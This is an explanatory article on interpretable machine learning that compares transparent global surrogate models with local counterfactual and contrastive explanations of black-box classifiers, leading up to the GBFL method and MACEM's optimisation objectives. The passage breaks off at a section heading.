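# Training a transparent global surrogate to agree with a black-box classifier's local contrastive explanations

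## Two ways to explain a classifier, and how they can disagree

Lenders, insurers and hospitals use complicated machine learning models to sort people into classes such as "approve" and "reject". There are two usual ways to explain what such a model does. One is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the one too complicated to read. The other is to take a single decision and look for a small change to the case that would have reversed it. These explanations can contradict each other even though they describe the same model. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati et al., 2020) proposes Global Boolean Feature Learning (GBFL), a method for training a surrogate that agrees with the single-case explanations, and a metric for how well any surrogate agrees with them.

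### Classifiers, black boxes and models a person can read

A classifier assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as an applicant, and each column holds a feature, such as salary, debt or age. The rule for assigning classes is learned from data rather than written by hand. A learning algorithm takes past rows with their correct classes, called labels, and adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels.

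A trained classifier is often a black box, meaning that people can query it but cannot read how it works. Sometimes the owner keeps the workings secret, but more often they are too complex to understand. A neural network computes its answer from hundreds or millions of learned numbers, and the effect of a higher salary may depend on the debt, the age and everything else in the row.

A model is transparent if a person can trace every decision it makes. The standard example is a small decision tree. It starts with one test, such as whether the salary is at least 63 thousand, and the result determines which of two branches the case follows. Each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the class. The test results along the path, joined by "and", are the reason for the decision. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, in which the first rule that applies decides the class.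 For example, it might reject a case if the debt exceeds 40 thousand, otherwise approve it if the salary is at least 63 thousand, and otherwise reject it. Both kinds of model are transparent only while they are small, since a tree with thousands of leaves is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

A lender that used a small tree from the start, instead of a black box, would often lose some accuracy. Many organisations prefer black boxes for this reason, although Pedapati and colleagues grant that readable models for tabular data can sometimes compete with complex ones. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) report a typical gap in *REASONX*. On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than 50 thousand dollars, a tree at most three tests deep was right 80.2% of the time, while XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many trees, was right 85.1% of the time.

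### Explaining one case, explaining the whole

A local explanation concerns one decision. The relevant kind here is the counterfactual, a copy of an input changed as little as possible so that the black box puts it in a different class. In an example from Pedapati and colleagues, a lender's model rejects an applicant aged 27 with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. If the salary is raised to 70,000 and nothing else changes, the model approves. The changed row is the counterfactual, and the applicant can see from it what would have had to be different.

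Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, put the definition in a general form. Write $B$ for the black box, $x$ for the input and $c$ for the class the applicant would like. The counterfactual is

$$x' = \underset{z\,:\,B(z)=c}{\mathrm{argmin}}\; q(z, x),$$

the row $z$ that minimises some quantity $q$ among all the rows that the black box puts in class $c$. Most methods take $q$ to be a distance, so that the answer is the nearest row on the other side. Some add further conditions, for instance that age and sex must stay fixed.

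Such an explanation is contrastive because it explains the decision by comparing the input with another one. GBFL uses two kinds of contrast point. Pertinent negatives flip the decision, and pertinent positives are pared-down inputs that keep it. These explanations don't describe cause and effect in the applicant's life. Taking a second job to earn more may also change other entries in the row, but the counterfactual covers only what the classifier does with the row as written.

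A global explanation covers the classifier as a whole. The usual way to get one for a black box is to train a transparent surrogate: collect many inputs, record the class that the black box gives to each, and fit a small tree or rule list to those answers. (Surrogates can also be local, fitted only to the surroundings of one input. Unless the word "local" appears, "surrogate" below means the global kind.)

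### Accuracy and fidelity

Two different scores apply to a surrogate, and they are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model predicts the true label. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate predicts the same class as the black box. With $T$ for the transparent surrogate, and $y_i$ for the true label of the $i$-th of $n$ inputs,

$$\text{accuracy}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{fidelity}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T(x_i)=B(x_i)],$$

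where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the black box wrongly rejects a good customer, a surrogate that also rejects her gains fidelity and loses accuracy. For an explanation this is right: people who want to know what the lender's model does need to see its mistakes as well.

A surrogate's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can differ from the black box's. With only two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. State and colleagues fitted a surrogate tree three tests deep to the XGBoost model above and measured a fidelity of 92.1%. If that figure and the black box's accuracy of 85.1% come from the same cases, fidelity alone only places the surrogate's accuracy in a wide range, between 77.2% and 93.0%.

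Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the same problem in regression, where models predict a number instead of a class. In several cases, a surrogate with high fidelity to a neural network predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model trained on that data. The surrogate had captured most of the network's behavior but missed the part that made the network useful for prediction.

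State and colleagues' surrogate trees, limited to a depth of three, reached fidelities between 76.7% and 98.3% across five income and credit datasets. On Adult Income, raising the maximum depth from three to four and then five increased fidelity from 92.1% to 94.0% and then 94.8%, but made the rules longer. Someone who has trained a surrogate with 98% fidelity might reasonably consider it good enough.

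### A loan example

Suppose a lender's black box considers only salary and approves anyone who earns 60 thousand or more. The lender trains a surrogate tree on the black box's answers, and the resulting tree has a single split, at 63 thousand. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 earn less than 60 thousand, 20 earn at least 60 but less than 63, and 580 earn 63 or more. The surrogate disagrees with the black box only on the 20 in the middle, so its fidelity is 98%.

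Now the lender also sends each applicant a counterfactual. A rejected applicant gets the message "earn 60.5 thousand and you are approved", which is true of the black box. But the surrogate rejects an applicant who earns 60.5 thousand. It therefore contradicts the message to every applicant below 60 thousand, since the nearest approved salary is the same for all of them.

| Salary (thousands) | Applicants | Black box | Surrogate | Counterfactual salary | Black box on the counterfactual | Surrogate on the counterfactual |
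|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60 | 400 | reject | reject | 60.5 | approve | reject |
| 60 to below 63 | 20 | approve | reject | 59.5 | reject | reject |
| 63 or more | 580 | approve | approve | 59.5 | reject | reject |

The damage is all on one side. Approved applicants have counterfactuals just below 60, where both models reject, so nothing looks wrong there. Had the tree split at 57 instead, the rejected applicants' messages would have checked out and the approved applicants' would have failed. Taking each applicant together with his or her counterfactual, the surrogate agrees with the black box on both for 580 people out of 1,000. (The GBFL paper's metric, local consistency, rests on a count of this sort.)

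The problem is worse if the 20 applicants in the middle never apply. The surrogate then has 100% fidelity on the remaining 980 but still contradicts all 400 counterfactuals. A learning algorithm trained only on those 980 rows has no basis for choosing a split at 60 over one at 63, because every split in the empty gap scores the same.

### Why a high average misses the boundary

Fidelity is an average over the data, and counterfactuals are not a representative sample of that data. A search for the smallest change that flips the black box's decision stops just past its decision boundary, the line in the input space where the class changes, so counterfactuals lie close to that boundary. A good surrogate's errors are also there, in the strip between its own boundary and the black box's. A large share of the counterfactuals can therefore fall in the strip even if few real applicants do.

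Let $D$ be the set of possible inputs on which $T$ and $B$ disagree. Fidelity is one minus the share of real inputs in $D$, and the rate of contradicted counterfactuals is the share of counterfactuals in $D$. A small value for one share doesn't limit the other. In the loan example, $D$ contains 2% of the real inputs and 40% of the counterfactuals.

With one feature, the surrogate seems easy to repair by moving the split. But real black boxes have boundaries that bend through twenty or more features, and a small tree has only a handful of straight cuts to approximate them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes surrogate training as usually aiming for a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity, and warns that a global surrogate can smooth over regions where the original behaves differently. It recommends that analysts report where the local and global views disagree and flag the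 regions where the surrogate is unreliable. This is sensible advice, but in the loan example analysts would have to flag the region that every rejected applicant has been told to aim for.

Research on retraining provides good evidence of how often counterfactuals fail on a close copy of a model. Black and colleagues trained a neural network, computed counterfactuals for it, and then trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting values or only in the absence of a single training row. On three credit datasets, the new networks classified counterfactuals chosen for the smallest total change differently from the original network in 30% to 43% of cases in some settings, and in up to 78% in the worst. A three-test tree is normally a much rougher copy than these networks, so there is little reason to expect counterfactuals to fail less often on it, although Black and colleagues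 did not test trees.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, report a similar problem on HELOC, a dataset of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. Counterfactuals from a standard method flipped the original model's decision more than 99% of the time. After the model was retrained with some additional data, they still flipped the decision in an average of 80% of the retrained models when the classifier was a neural network, but in only 42% when it was a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier with a single straight boundary.

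One could change the counterfactuals instead of the surrogate. If the lender writes "earn 64" in place of "earn 60.5", both models approve. Kostrzewa and colleagues do something like this for retrained models, by looking for counterfactuals in regions where many versions of the classifier agree. For the neural network on HELOC, this raised the 80% to 99.9% but made the average change about four fifths larger. An applicant would be told to get a bigger raise than the lender actually requires. Distance alone also doesn't make a counterfactual reliable. Black and colleagues found almost no relation between how far away a counterfactual was and how often it failed, because in a neural network a step away from one boundary can be a step towards another.

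### Who needs the two to agree

The applicant who reaches 60.5 thousand will get the loan, because the black box makes the decision, not the surrogate. The contradiction harms anyone who relies on the surrogate, such as a loan officer who uses the tree to advise customers, an auditor who checks letters against it, or an applicant who has seen both explanations. They can't tell from the explanations alone which of the two is false.

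A lender could try to avoid this by reading the counterfactuals off the tree, so that the two explanations match by construction, but its letters would then contain the error. It would tell rejected applicants that they need 63 thousand when 60 is enough, and would wrongly tell an approved applicant with 65 that she would have been rejected at 62. State and colleagues, whose tool draws contrastive explanations from surrogate trees, provide a check against the black box for this reason.

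Hospitals face the same difficulty. Suppose a model flags patients at high risk of readmission, and the ward has a one-page tree that summarises it. For one patient, the local explanation is that the model would not have flagged them if their blood pressure had been 138 instead of 150. If the tree's cutoff is 135, it would still flag the patient at 138, and a doctor given both explanations cannot use either with confidence. The standard test of a counterfactual would not catch this disagreement, because it does not check the tree's prediction. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of explanation methods for medical use, defines a valid counterfactual as one that changes the model's prediction, which this one does.

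EU law also affects how lenders explain automated credit decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. But a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to describing a counterfactual.

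According to the Austrian court, the credit agency had also given the woman information suggesting she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had gone against her. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that, if this was established, her right to an explanation covered the difference between the two results. The judgment does not mention surrogates, and reading it as a duty to make them consistent would be a stretch, but a lender that gives applicants a tree with a split at 63 is describing a procedure it did not apply.

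Pedapati and colleagues argue that in finance and healthcare, both local and global explanations should be faithful to the deployed model, and that a surrogate trained only to match the model's outputs may miss its local behaviour. They ask whether one can train a readable model that predicts well across the data and also agrees with the black box's local explanations of individual cases.

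## Surrogates trained on predictions alone, from the 1990s to 2019

The simplest way to build a surrogate tree is to run an ordinary tree-learning algorithm on the training rows, using the black box's predictions as labels. CART, a standard algorithm, tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each branch. Each split leaves fewer rows for the next. If every split divides the rows evenly, a dataset of 1,000 applicants leaves 125 at a node three levels down and about 30 at five levels, so the algorithm chooses the lower thresholds from little data. Much of the work from the 1990s to 2019 tried to make up for this shortage or to get more from the black box than a class label for each row.

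### TREPAN: growing a tree with queries

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that a surrogate does not have to make do with the existing data, since a trained network can label any row that someone makes up. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle, a source that returns the class of any input on request. With the settings of their experiments, it works like this:

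1. TREPAN labels the training rows with the network's predictions and starts from a tree that is a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a further split could raise fidelity the most.
3. It collects at least 1,000 labelled rows for that leaf. If too few training rows get that far, it makes up more by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests already on the path. The network labels the new rows.
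4. It finds the best single test and then tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three: salary above 60 thousand, debt below 20 thousand, five years in the same job".
5. It stops splitting a node once the samples show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same class. It stops altogether at 15 internal nodes.

The choice in step 2 depends on a score for each node $n$:

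$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr).$$

Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and get the wrong class. In the loan example, the surrogate splits at 63 thousand and the black box at 60 thousand. The lower leaf holds 420 of the 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 20 of them, so its score is 0.02. In a larger tree, every leaf with a higher score would be split before this one, even though the tree is wrong about 40% of the counterfactuals and all of those errors fall in this leaf.

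Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on congressional voting records, heart disease and two DNA tasks. Fidelity on held-out data ranged from 85.7%, for recognising promoters in DNA, to 95.9%, for the voting records. The trees were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the true labels. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% accuracy, C4.5's 71.0% and the network 84.5%. On the task of finding protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. However, an m-of-n test packs several conditions into one node, and counting conditions instead of nodes narrows the gap to 36 against 155.

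TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up rows separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job and use up splits on applicants who couldn't exist. But the made-up rows also help fill gaps in the data. TREPAN smooths its estimate of each numerical feature's distribution, so it would place some applicants between 60 and 63 thousand even if no real ones were there, and it would then have a basis for preferring a split at 60. The estimated distribution determines how many rows fall in that gap, because TREPAN doesn't concentrate its sampling near the classifier's boundary.

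TREPAN had many successors. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists a version that grows an ordinary CART tree from TREPAN's samples and another that uses fuzzy tests. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which estimates how many labelled examples and internal nodes a tree needs to keep its error below a chosen limit with high probability, a guarantee called "probably approximately correct". Like fidelity, this error is an average over inputs.

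### Copying scores instead of classes

Model compression had a different aim at first, to reduce the memory and computation that large models need. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) set out to replace ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too big for devices such as hearing aids, with one small, fast model. They run unlabelled data through the large model, record its outputs and train the small model to reproduce them. The small model can be a neural network, which is no easier to read than the original. If it is a tree instead, the method is the same as the one at the start of this section, but with more rows of data.

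Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea into distillation, which copies the network's scores for all the classes and not only the winning class. A network computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns these numbers into probabilities. Distillation first divides them by a temperature $t$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}.$$

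The small model then learns probabilities $q_k$ that minimise $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, their cross-entropy with the network's probabilities $p_k$. If the network's raw scores for "approve" and "reject" are 4 and 1, it gives "approve" a probability of 95% at $t=1$ and 73% at $t=3$. A higher temperature gives the losing classes more probability, so they have more effect on the small model's training.

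Soft scores carry some information about the boundary. Two applicants whom the black box approves with probabilities of 98% and 53% look identical in hard labels, but the soft scores show that the decision on the second was close. They do not show which change would have reversed it, a lower salary or a higher debt. A counterfactual does, and distillation never asks for one. (Distillation returns later as a baseline in the GBFL experiments.)

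### Active sampling and its guarantee

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) returned to querying the black box and improved how to generate the rows. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the training inputs. This preserves some of the links between features, since older people with long careers, for example, can form their own cluster. To split a leaf, the algorithm draws new rows from the part of this distribution that satisfies every test on the path to that leaf, and the black box labels them. Born-again trees, an older method, sample without regard to these tests and discard the rows that fail them, which leaves few rows deep in the tree.

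Let $C$ be the tests on the path to a leaf, and $B$ the black box. The impurity of the leaf is

$$H(B,C)=\Pr[C]\,\Bigl(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[B(x)=y\mid C]^2\Bigr),$$

which is zero if all inputs in the leaf get the same class. The algorithm picks the feature $i$ and threshold $t$ with the largest gain,

$$G(i,t)=H(B,C)-H(B,\,C\wedge x_i\le t)-H(B,\,C\wedge x_i>t),$$

and then splits the leaf whose best split has the highest gain.

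Bastani and colleagues proved that this procedure converges. Let $T^*$ be the tree it would build with unlimited samples. Under mild conditions, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, enough samples give a tree that agrees with $T^*$ on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem does not compare $T^*$ with the black box. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone whose salary is more than twice their debt. Its boundary is a slanted line, which a small tree can only approximate with a staircase. More samples fix the positions of the steps, but the strips between the steps and the line remain, and counterfactuals will fall into them.

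In the experiments, the trees beat CART on all twelve combinations of dataset and black box. For classifiers, the measure of fidelity was the F1 score, which balances the share of predicted positives that are correct against the share of actual positives that the model finds. The trees scored between 0.842 and 0.997 on this measure, ahead of CART by 0.003 to 0.082.

Bastani and colleagues extracted ten surrogate trees from the same random forest, a model that lets many trees vote, which predicted diabetes risk. They then compared the surrogates node by node. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold, and with 20,000 samples, 67% did. Even with the larger sample, a third of the tests changed between runs on the same forest, so whether a surrogate's cutoff agrees with a given counterfactual explanation may depend partly on chance.

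They also had 46 graduate students answer questions using the tree or a rule list, and checked whether the correct answers under each surrogate also held for the forest. Some questions were about the effect of a change, such as whether quitting would lower the risk of smokers over a certain age. The tree matched the forest on all four questions that could be checked, and the rule list on three. This comes close to testing a surrogate against contrastive explanations, but it covers very few questions, and whole groups of patients rather than individuals.

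### Decision sets: optimising for fidelity and brevity

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, chose a surrogate made of unordered if-then rules, called a decision set, and gave it two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as smokers over 50, and the inner rules state how the black box classifies people in that group. Their method, BETA, takes a pool of conditions that occur often in the data and looks for the set of rules $R$ that maximises

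$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R).$$

One of the five terms rewards agreement with the black box. The other four reward coverage and brevity, and discourage overlap between rules and between the features used at the two levels. The weights $\lambda_i$ set the terms' relative importance. The user caps the number of rules, their length and the number of groups, and can also choose the features for the outer conditions, for example to see how the model classifies smokers.

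Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. BETA instead uses a local search that deletes and exchanges rules, and the search is guaranteed to reach at least about one fifth of the best possible total. A set of rules could meet this guarantee and still misdescribe the black box completely, because the agreement term is a large constant minus the number of disagreements. The constant is the number of inputs $N$ times the number of candidate outer conditions times the number of candidate inner ones. With 100 candidates of each kind, it equals $10{,}000N$, and twenty rules that were all wrong about every input would subtract only $20N$, or 0.2%. Any confidence in the rules' fidelity therefore has to come from experiments.

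Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on the health records of about 33,000 people, using a five-layer neural network that predicted depression. BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of cases using 5 groups, whereas LIME, which builds its global explanation from local linear models, needed about 20 for the same agreement. They then asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour. Those given BETA's rules answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds on average. Those given a decision list, an older name for a rule list, answered 83.7% correctly and took 369 seconds.

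### ProfWeight: changing the weights, keeping the labels

Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, kept the true labels and took from the network only a weight for each row. Their method, ProfWeight, attaches probes to the network's layers. A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from one layer's output. ProfWeight then trains the small model in the ordinary way, keeps the set $I$ of probes that are more accurate than it by a chosen margin, and gives row $i$ the weight

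$$w_i=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{u\in I}p_u(y_i\mid x_i),$$

the average confidence of those probes in the true label $y_i$. (Another version learns the weights with a small neural network.) Finally, it trains the small model again on the weighted rows. The idea is that the network recognises easy rows early and hard rows late or never, and that a small tree does better if it gives up on the hard ones.

The main test used data from a chip factory, where engineers wanted to predict whether an etching process had removed too much metal, too little or the right amount. The data had 5,104 measurements for each of 100,023 wafers. A neural network was right 91.2% of the time, but the engineers preferred decision trees, and CART reached only 74.3%. Distillation, at the best of ten temperatures, raised this to 75.6%, the extraction method of Bastani and colleagues gave 77.5%, and ProfWeight reached 87.3%.

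These figures measure accuracy, and ProfWeight does not try to imitate the network's mistakes. If the network is right on 91.2% of wafers and the tree on 87.3%, they could agree on anywhere from 78.5% to 96.1% of wafers. ProfWeight also needs the network's inner layers, so it would not work on a black box that people can only query. Its weights may even make the tree less consistent with counterfactuals, because they reduce the influence of hard rows on the tree's splits, and those rows often lie close to the boundary between classes.

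### Rules learned directly from labelled data

Many readable models do not imitate another model. Rule lists and two-level boolean rules, for example, can be learned directly from past cases and their true outcomes. A two-level boolean rule joins several "and" conditions with "or", as in "approve if the salary is at least 60 thousand and the debt is below 20 thousand, or if the salary is at least 50 thousand and the applicant owns a house." *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) accordingly treats inherently interpretable models and surrogates as separate categories.

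The same learning algorithm can produce a classifier from the true labels $y_i$ or a surrogate from the black box's answers $B(x_i)$. For their user study, Lakkaraju and colleagues built surrogate decision lists with a method that other researchers had designed for true labels. Progress on learning from true labels therefore helps surrogates too. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) notes that most practical tree algorithms are heuristic because finding the best tree is so hard, but that since 2017 researchers have developed several that solve the problem exactly.

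| Method | Signal from the black box | Form of the surrogate | Agreement guaranteed or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Class of real and made-up rows | Tree with m-of-n tests | Measured fidelity of 85.7% to 95.9% |
| Model compression | Outputs on unlabelled rows | Any small model | No guarantee |
| Distillation | Softened class scores | Usually a small neural network | No guarantee; training reduces the gap in scores |
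| Active tree extraction | Class of rows sampled for each split | Tree | Converges to the unlimited-sample tree; measured F1 of 0.842 to 0.997 for classifiers |
| BETA | Class of each data row | Two-level decision set | One fifth of the best objective; measured fidelity of about 85% |
| ProfWeight | Confidence in the true label at inner layers | Any model that accepts row weights | None; measured accuracy only |
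| Direct rule learning | None | Rule list or boolean rule | None |

### Rudin's objection

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who had worked on directly learned rule lists, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues for making important decisions with readable models instead of building surrogates for black boxes. If a surrogate matched the black box on every possible input, the lender could deploy the surrogate instead. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it gives a false account of one decision in ten, and the reader cannot tell which ones are false. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate.

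Fidelity can also mislead even when the surrogate's predictions all match the black box's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still rely on different features from the black box. For instance, it can leave out race and use features that correlate with race instead.

The usual reply to Rudin concerns cases where the black box will stay in use. Bastani and colleagues argue that deploying a readable model often lowers accuracy, as in the chip factory, where the ordinary tree reached 74.3% and the network 91.2%. But that example also supports Rudin, because ProfWeight closed most of the gap and the engineers could then work with a tree instead of the network. A better reply is that the people who need the explanation, such as an auditor or a rejected loan applicant, often have no say in the choice of model.

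This justifies having a surrogate, but it does not answer the objection that the surrogate misdescribes some decisions. State and colleagues require high fidelity before reasoning about a black box through a tree, which reduces the number of misdescribed decisions but does not identify them. If a small tree must make some errors, it matters a good deal whether they fall on inputs that other explanations mention.

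### How such surrogates perform now

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared twelve ways of turning a 500-tree random forest into a readable model. They used 11 simulated settings, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public datasets, 39 for classification and 28 for regression. For reference, they also trained a single tree on the true outcomes. In most of the models, every leaf had to hold at least a tenth of the training rows, so those trees had at most ten leaves.

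They scored agreement with the forest on held-out rows and used no measures involving counterfactuals. The main results are ranks, which show which method imitates a forest best but not how closely. They also did little tuning and no pruning, which they say may have put the ordinary trees at a disadvantage.

Only six of the twelve methods could handle classification in the available software. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. It collects rules from the paths of the forest's trees and selects among them by their error on the true outcomes, so it is not a surrogate trained on predictions. It also needs access to the forest's internal structure. CTree and plain CART, two kinds of tree trained on the forest's predictions, ranked next. CTree chooses its splits with statistical tests. CART did best on the 13 largest datasets. SLIM,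 a tree with a separate simple model in each leaf, came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 regression datasets.

Training on the forest's predictions did not always help. In a simulated digit-recognition task with noisy displays and 17 irrelevant variables, the reference tree agreed with the forest more than any surrogate did, although it was not trained on the forest's predictions.

A surrogate could also match the forest's predictions without relying on the same variables, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof would lead one to expect. In a simulation where the class depended on an exclusive-or rule, the RuleFit method matched the forest's predictions best but used rather different variables. In the classification simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of variables picks the forest's most typical tree. Its trees had between 25 and 76 splits, compared with two to five for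 the most compact method. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that prediction agreement is not enough to explain a forest, and they advise analysts to compare several kinds of surrogate on their own data.

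## Contrastive explanations as an optimization problem, 2017 to 2019

Unlike these surrogates, GBFL needs a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative for each training row. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers formulated the search for them as an optimization problem and found ways to solve it using only queries to the classifier.

### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions. To find the altered row $x'$, they solve

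$$\underset{x'}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's score for the altered row, $y'$ is the score the applicant would like, and $d$ is a distance. If $\lambda$ is small, the search stays close to $x$ and may miss the target, so they raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the score is close enough. They also start from several random rows, because the search can get stuck at a row that no small step improves even though a better one lies elsewhere. They keep the best result and suggest offering the others as alternative explanations.

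For the distance they recommend

$$d(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_i$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature $i$ typically lies from its median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to leave most features unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much this choice matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam (LSAT) score. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average predicted grade. The table shows the answers for two students whose race stayed the same.

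| | Actual values | Squared distance, unscaled | Squared distance, scaled | Absolute distance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student predicted above average | Grade 3.1, LSAT 39.0 | Grade 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | Grade 3.0, LSAT 34.0 | Grade 3.1, LSAT 34.0 |
| Student predicted below average | Grade 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | Grade 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | Grade 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | Grade 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search mostly changes the grade average, because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores and changing them adds less to the distance. It even produces a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With scaling, the explanation for the same student and network is about the exam score instead.

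### Adding a point that keeps the decision

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) took the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but if there are no chills or sputum, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. The present symptoms that support the diagnosis are pertinent positives, and the absent symptoms whose presence would have changed it are pertinent negatives.

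The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) explains a neural network's classification of an input by finding a pertinent positive (PP) and a pertinent negative (PN). For an image of a handwritten 3, the PP is a small set of the image's pixels that the network still classifies as a 3. The PN is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. CEM can only delete pixels to get a PP and only add them to get a PN, whereas an ordinary counterfactual can do both at once. An optional term in the objective keeps the results realistic by penalizing images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct real examples, so it reconstructs unrealistic images badly.

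In these images, a black pixel has the value zero and carries no information, so "absent" is easy to define. It is not easy to define in a loan application, where a salary of zero is highly informative. CEM also needs gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the network's scores change with each feature, and it computes them from the network's internals. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) removed both obstacles with MACEM, the Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method, which GBFL uses to get its PPs and PNs. MACEM works with any classifier that returns a probability for each class rather than only the predicted class.

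### MACEM's two objectives

MACEM replaces zero with a base value $b_i$ for each feature, the value that carries the least information. Ideally the user supplies these values. Otherwise MACEM uses the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical features. These defaults assume that unusual values are informative. For example, most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so a record of cancer is informative.

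Let $a$ be the class that the black box gives to the input $x$, and $s_j(z)$ its score for class $j$ on a candidate row $z$. The PP is the row that solves

$$\underset{z}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\lambda\max\Bigl\{\max_{j\neq a}s_j(z)-s_a(z),\,-\kappa\Bigr\}+\beta\|z-b\|_1+\|z-b\|_2^2-\gamma\,p(z)$$

subject to $|z_i-b_i|\le|x_i-b_i|$ for every feature. The PN solves

$$\underset{z}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\lambda\max\Bigl\{s_a(z)-\max_{j\neq a}s_j(z),\,-\kappa\Bigr\}+\beta\|z-x\|_1+\|z-x\|_2^2-\gamma\,p(z)$$

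subject to $|z_i-b_i|\ge|x_i-b_i|$.

The term with $\lambda$ is the class loss. For a PN, it falls as the score of the best other class rises relative to the original class's score, until the other class leads by the margin $\kappa$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and a candidate row for a rejected applicant scores 0.55 for "approve" and 0.45 for "reject". The class has flipped, but the lead is only 0.1, so widening it still lowers the loss. The loss stops falling at 0.6 against 0.4. A larger margin therefore puts the PN further past the decision boundary. For a PP, the loss falls as the original class's lead grows, up to the same margin.

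The next two terms are penalties on distance. $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ adds up their squares. The absolute penalty grows as much with the first euro of a change as with the last, so a feature that barely helps is left unchanged. This keeps the number of changes low. The squared penalty is almost zero for tiny changes but very large for large ones, which keeps the changes small. Distance is measured from the base values for a PP and from the input for a PN.

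The last term rewards rows that are likely under $p$, an estimate of the real data distribution. Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero in all their experiments, so MACEM could return improbable combinations of values.

The constraints follow the medical idea. A PP can only remove information from the input, by moving features towards their base values, and a PN can only add information, by moving them away. For the rejected applicant in Pedapati and colleagues' example, cutting the debt from 30,000 to 20,000 gives a PP because the lender's model would still reject the application.

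### Searching with queries alone

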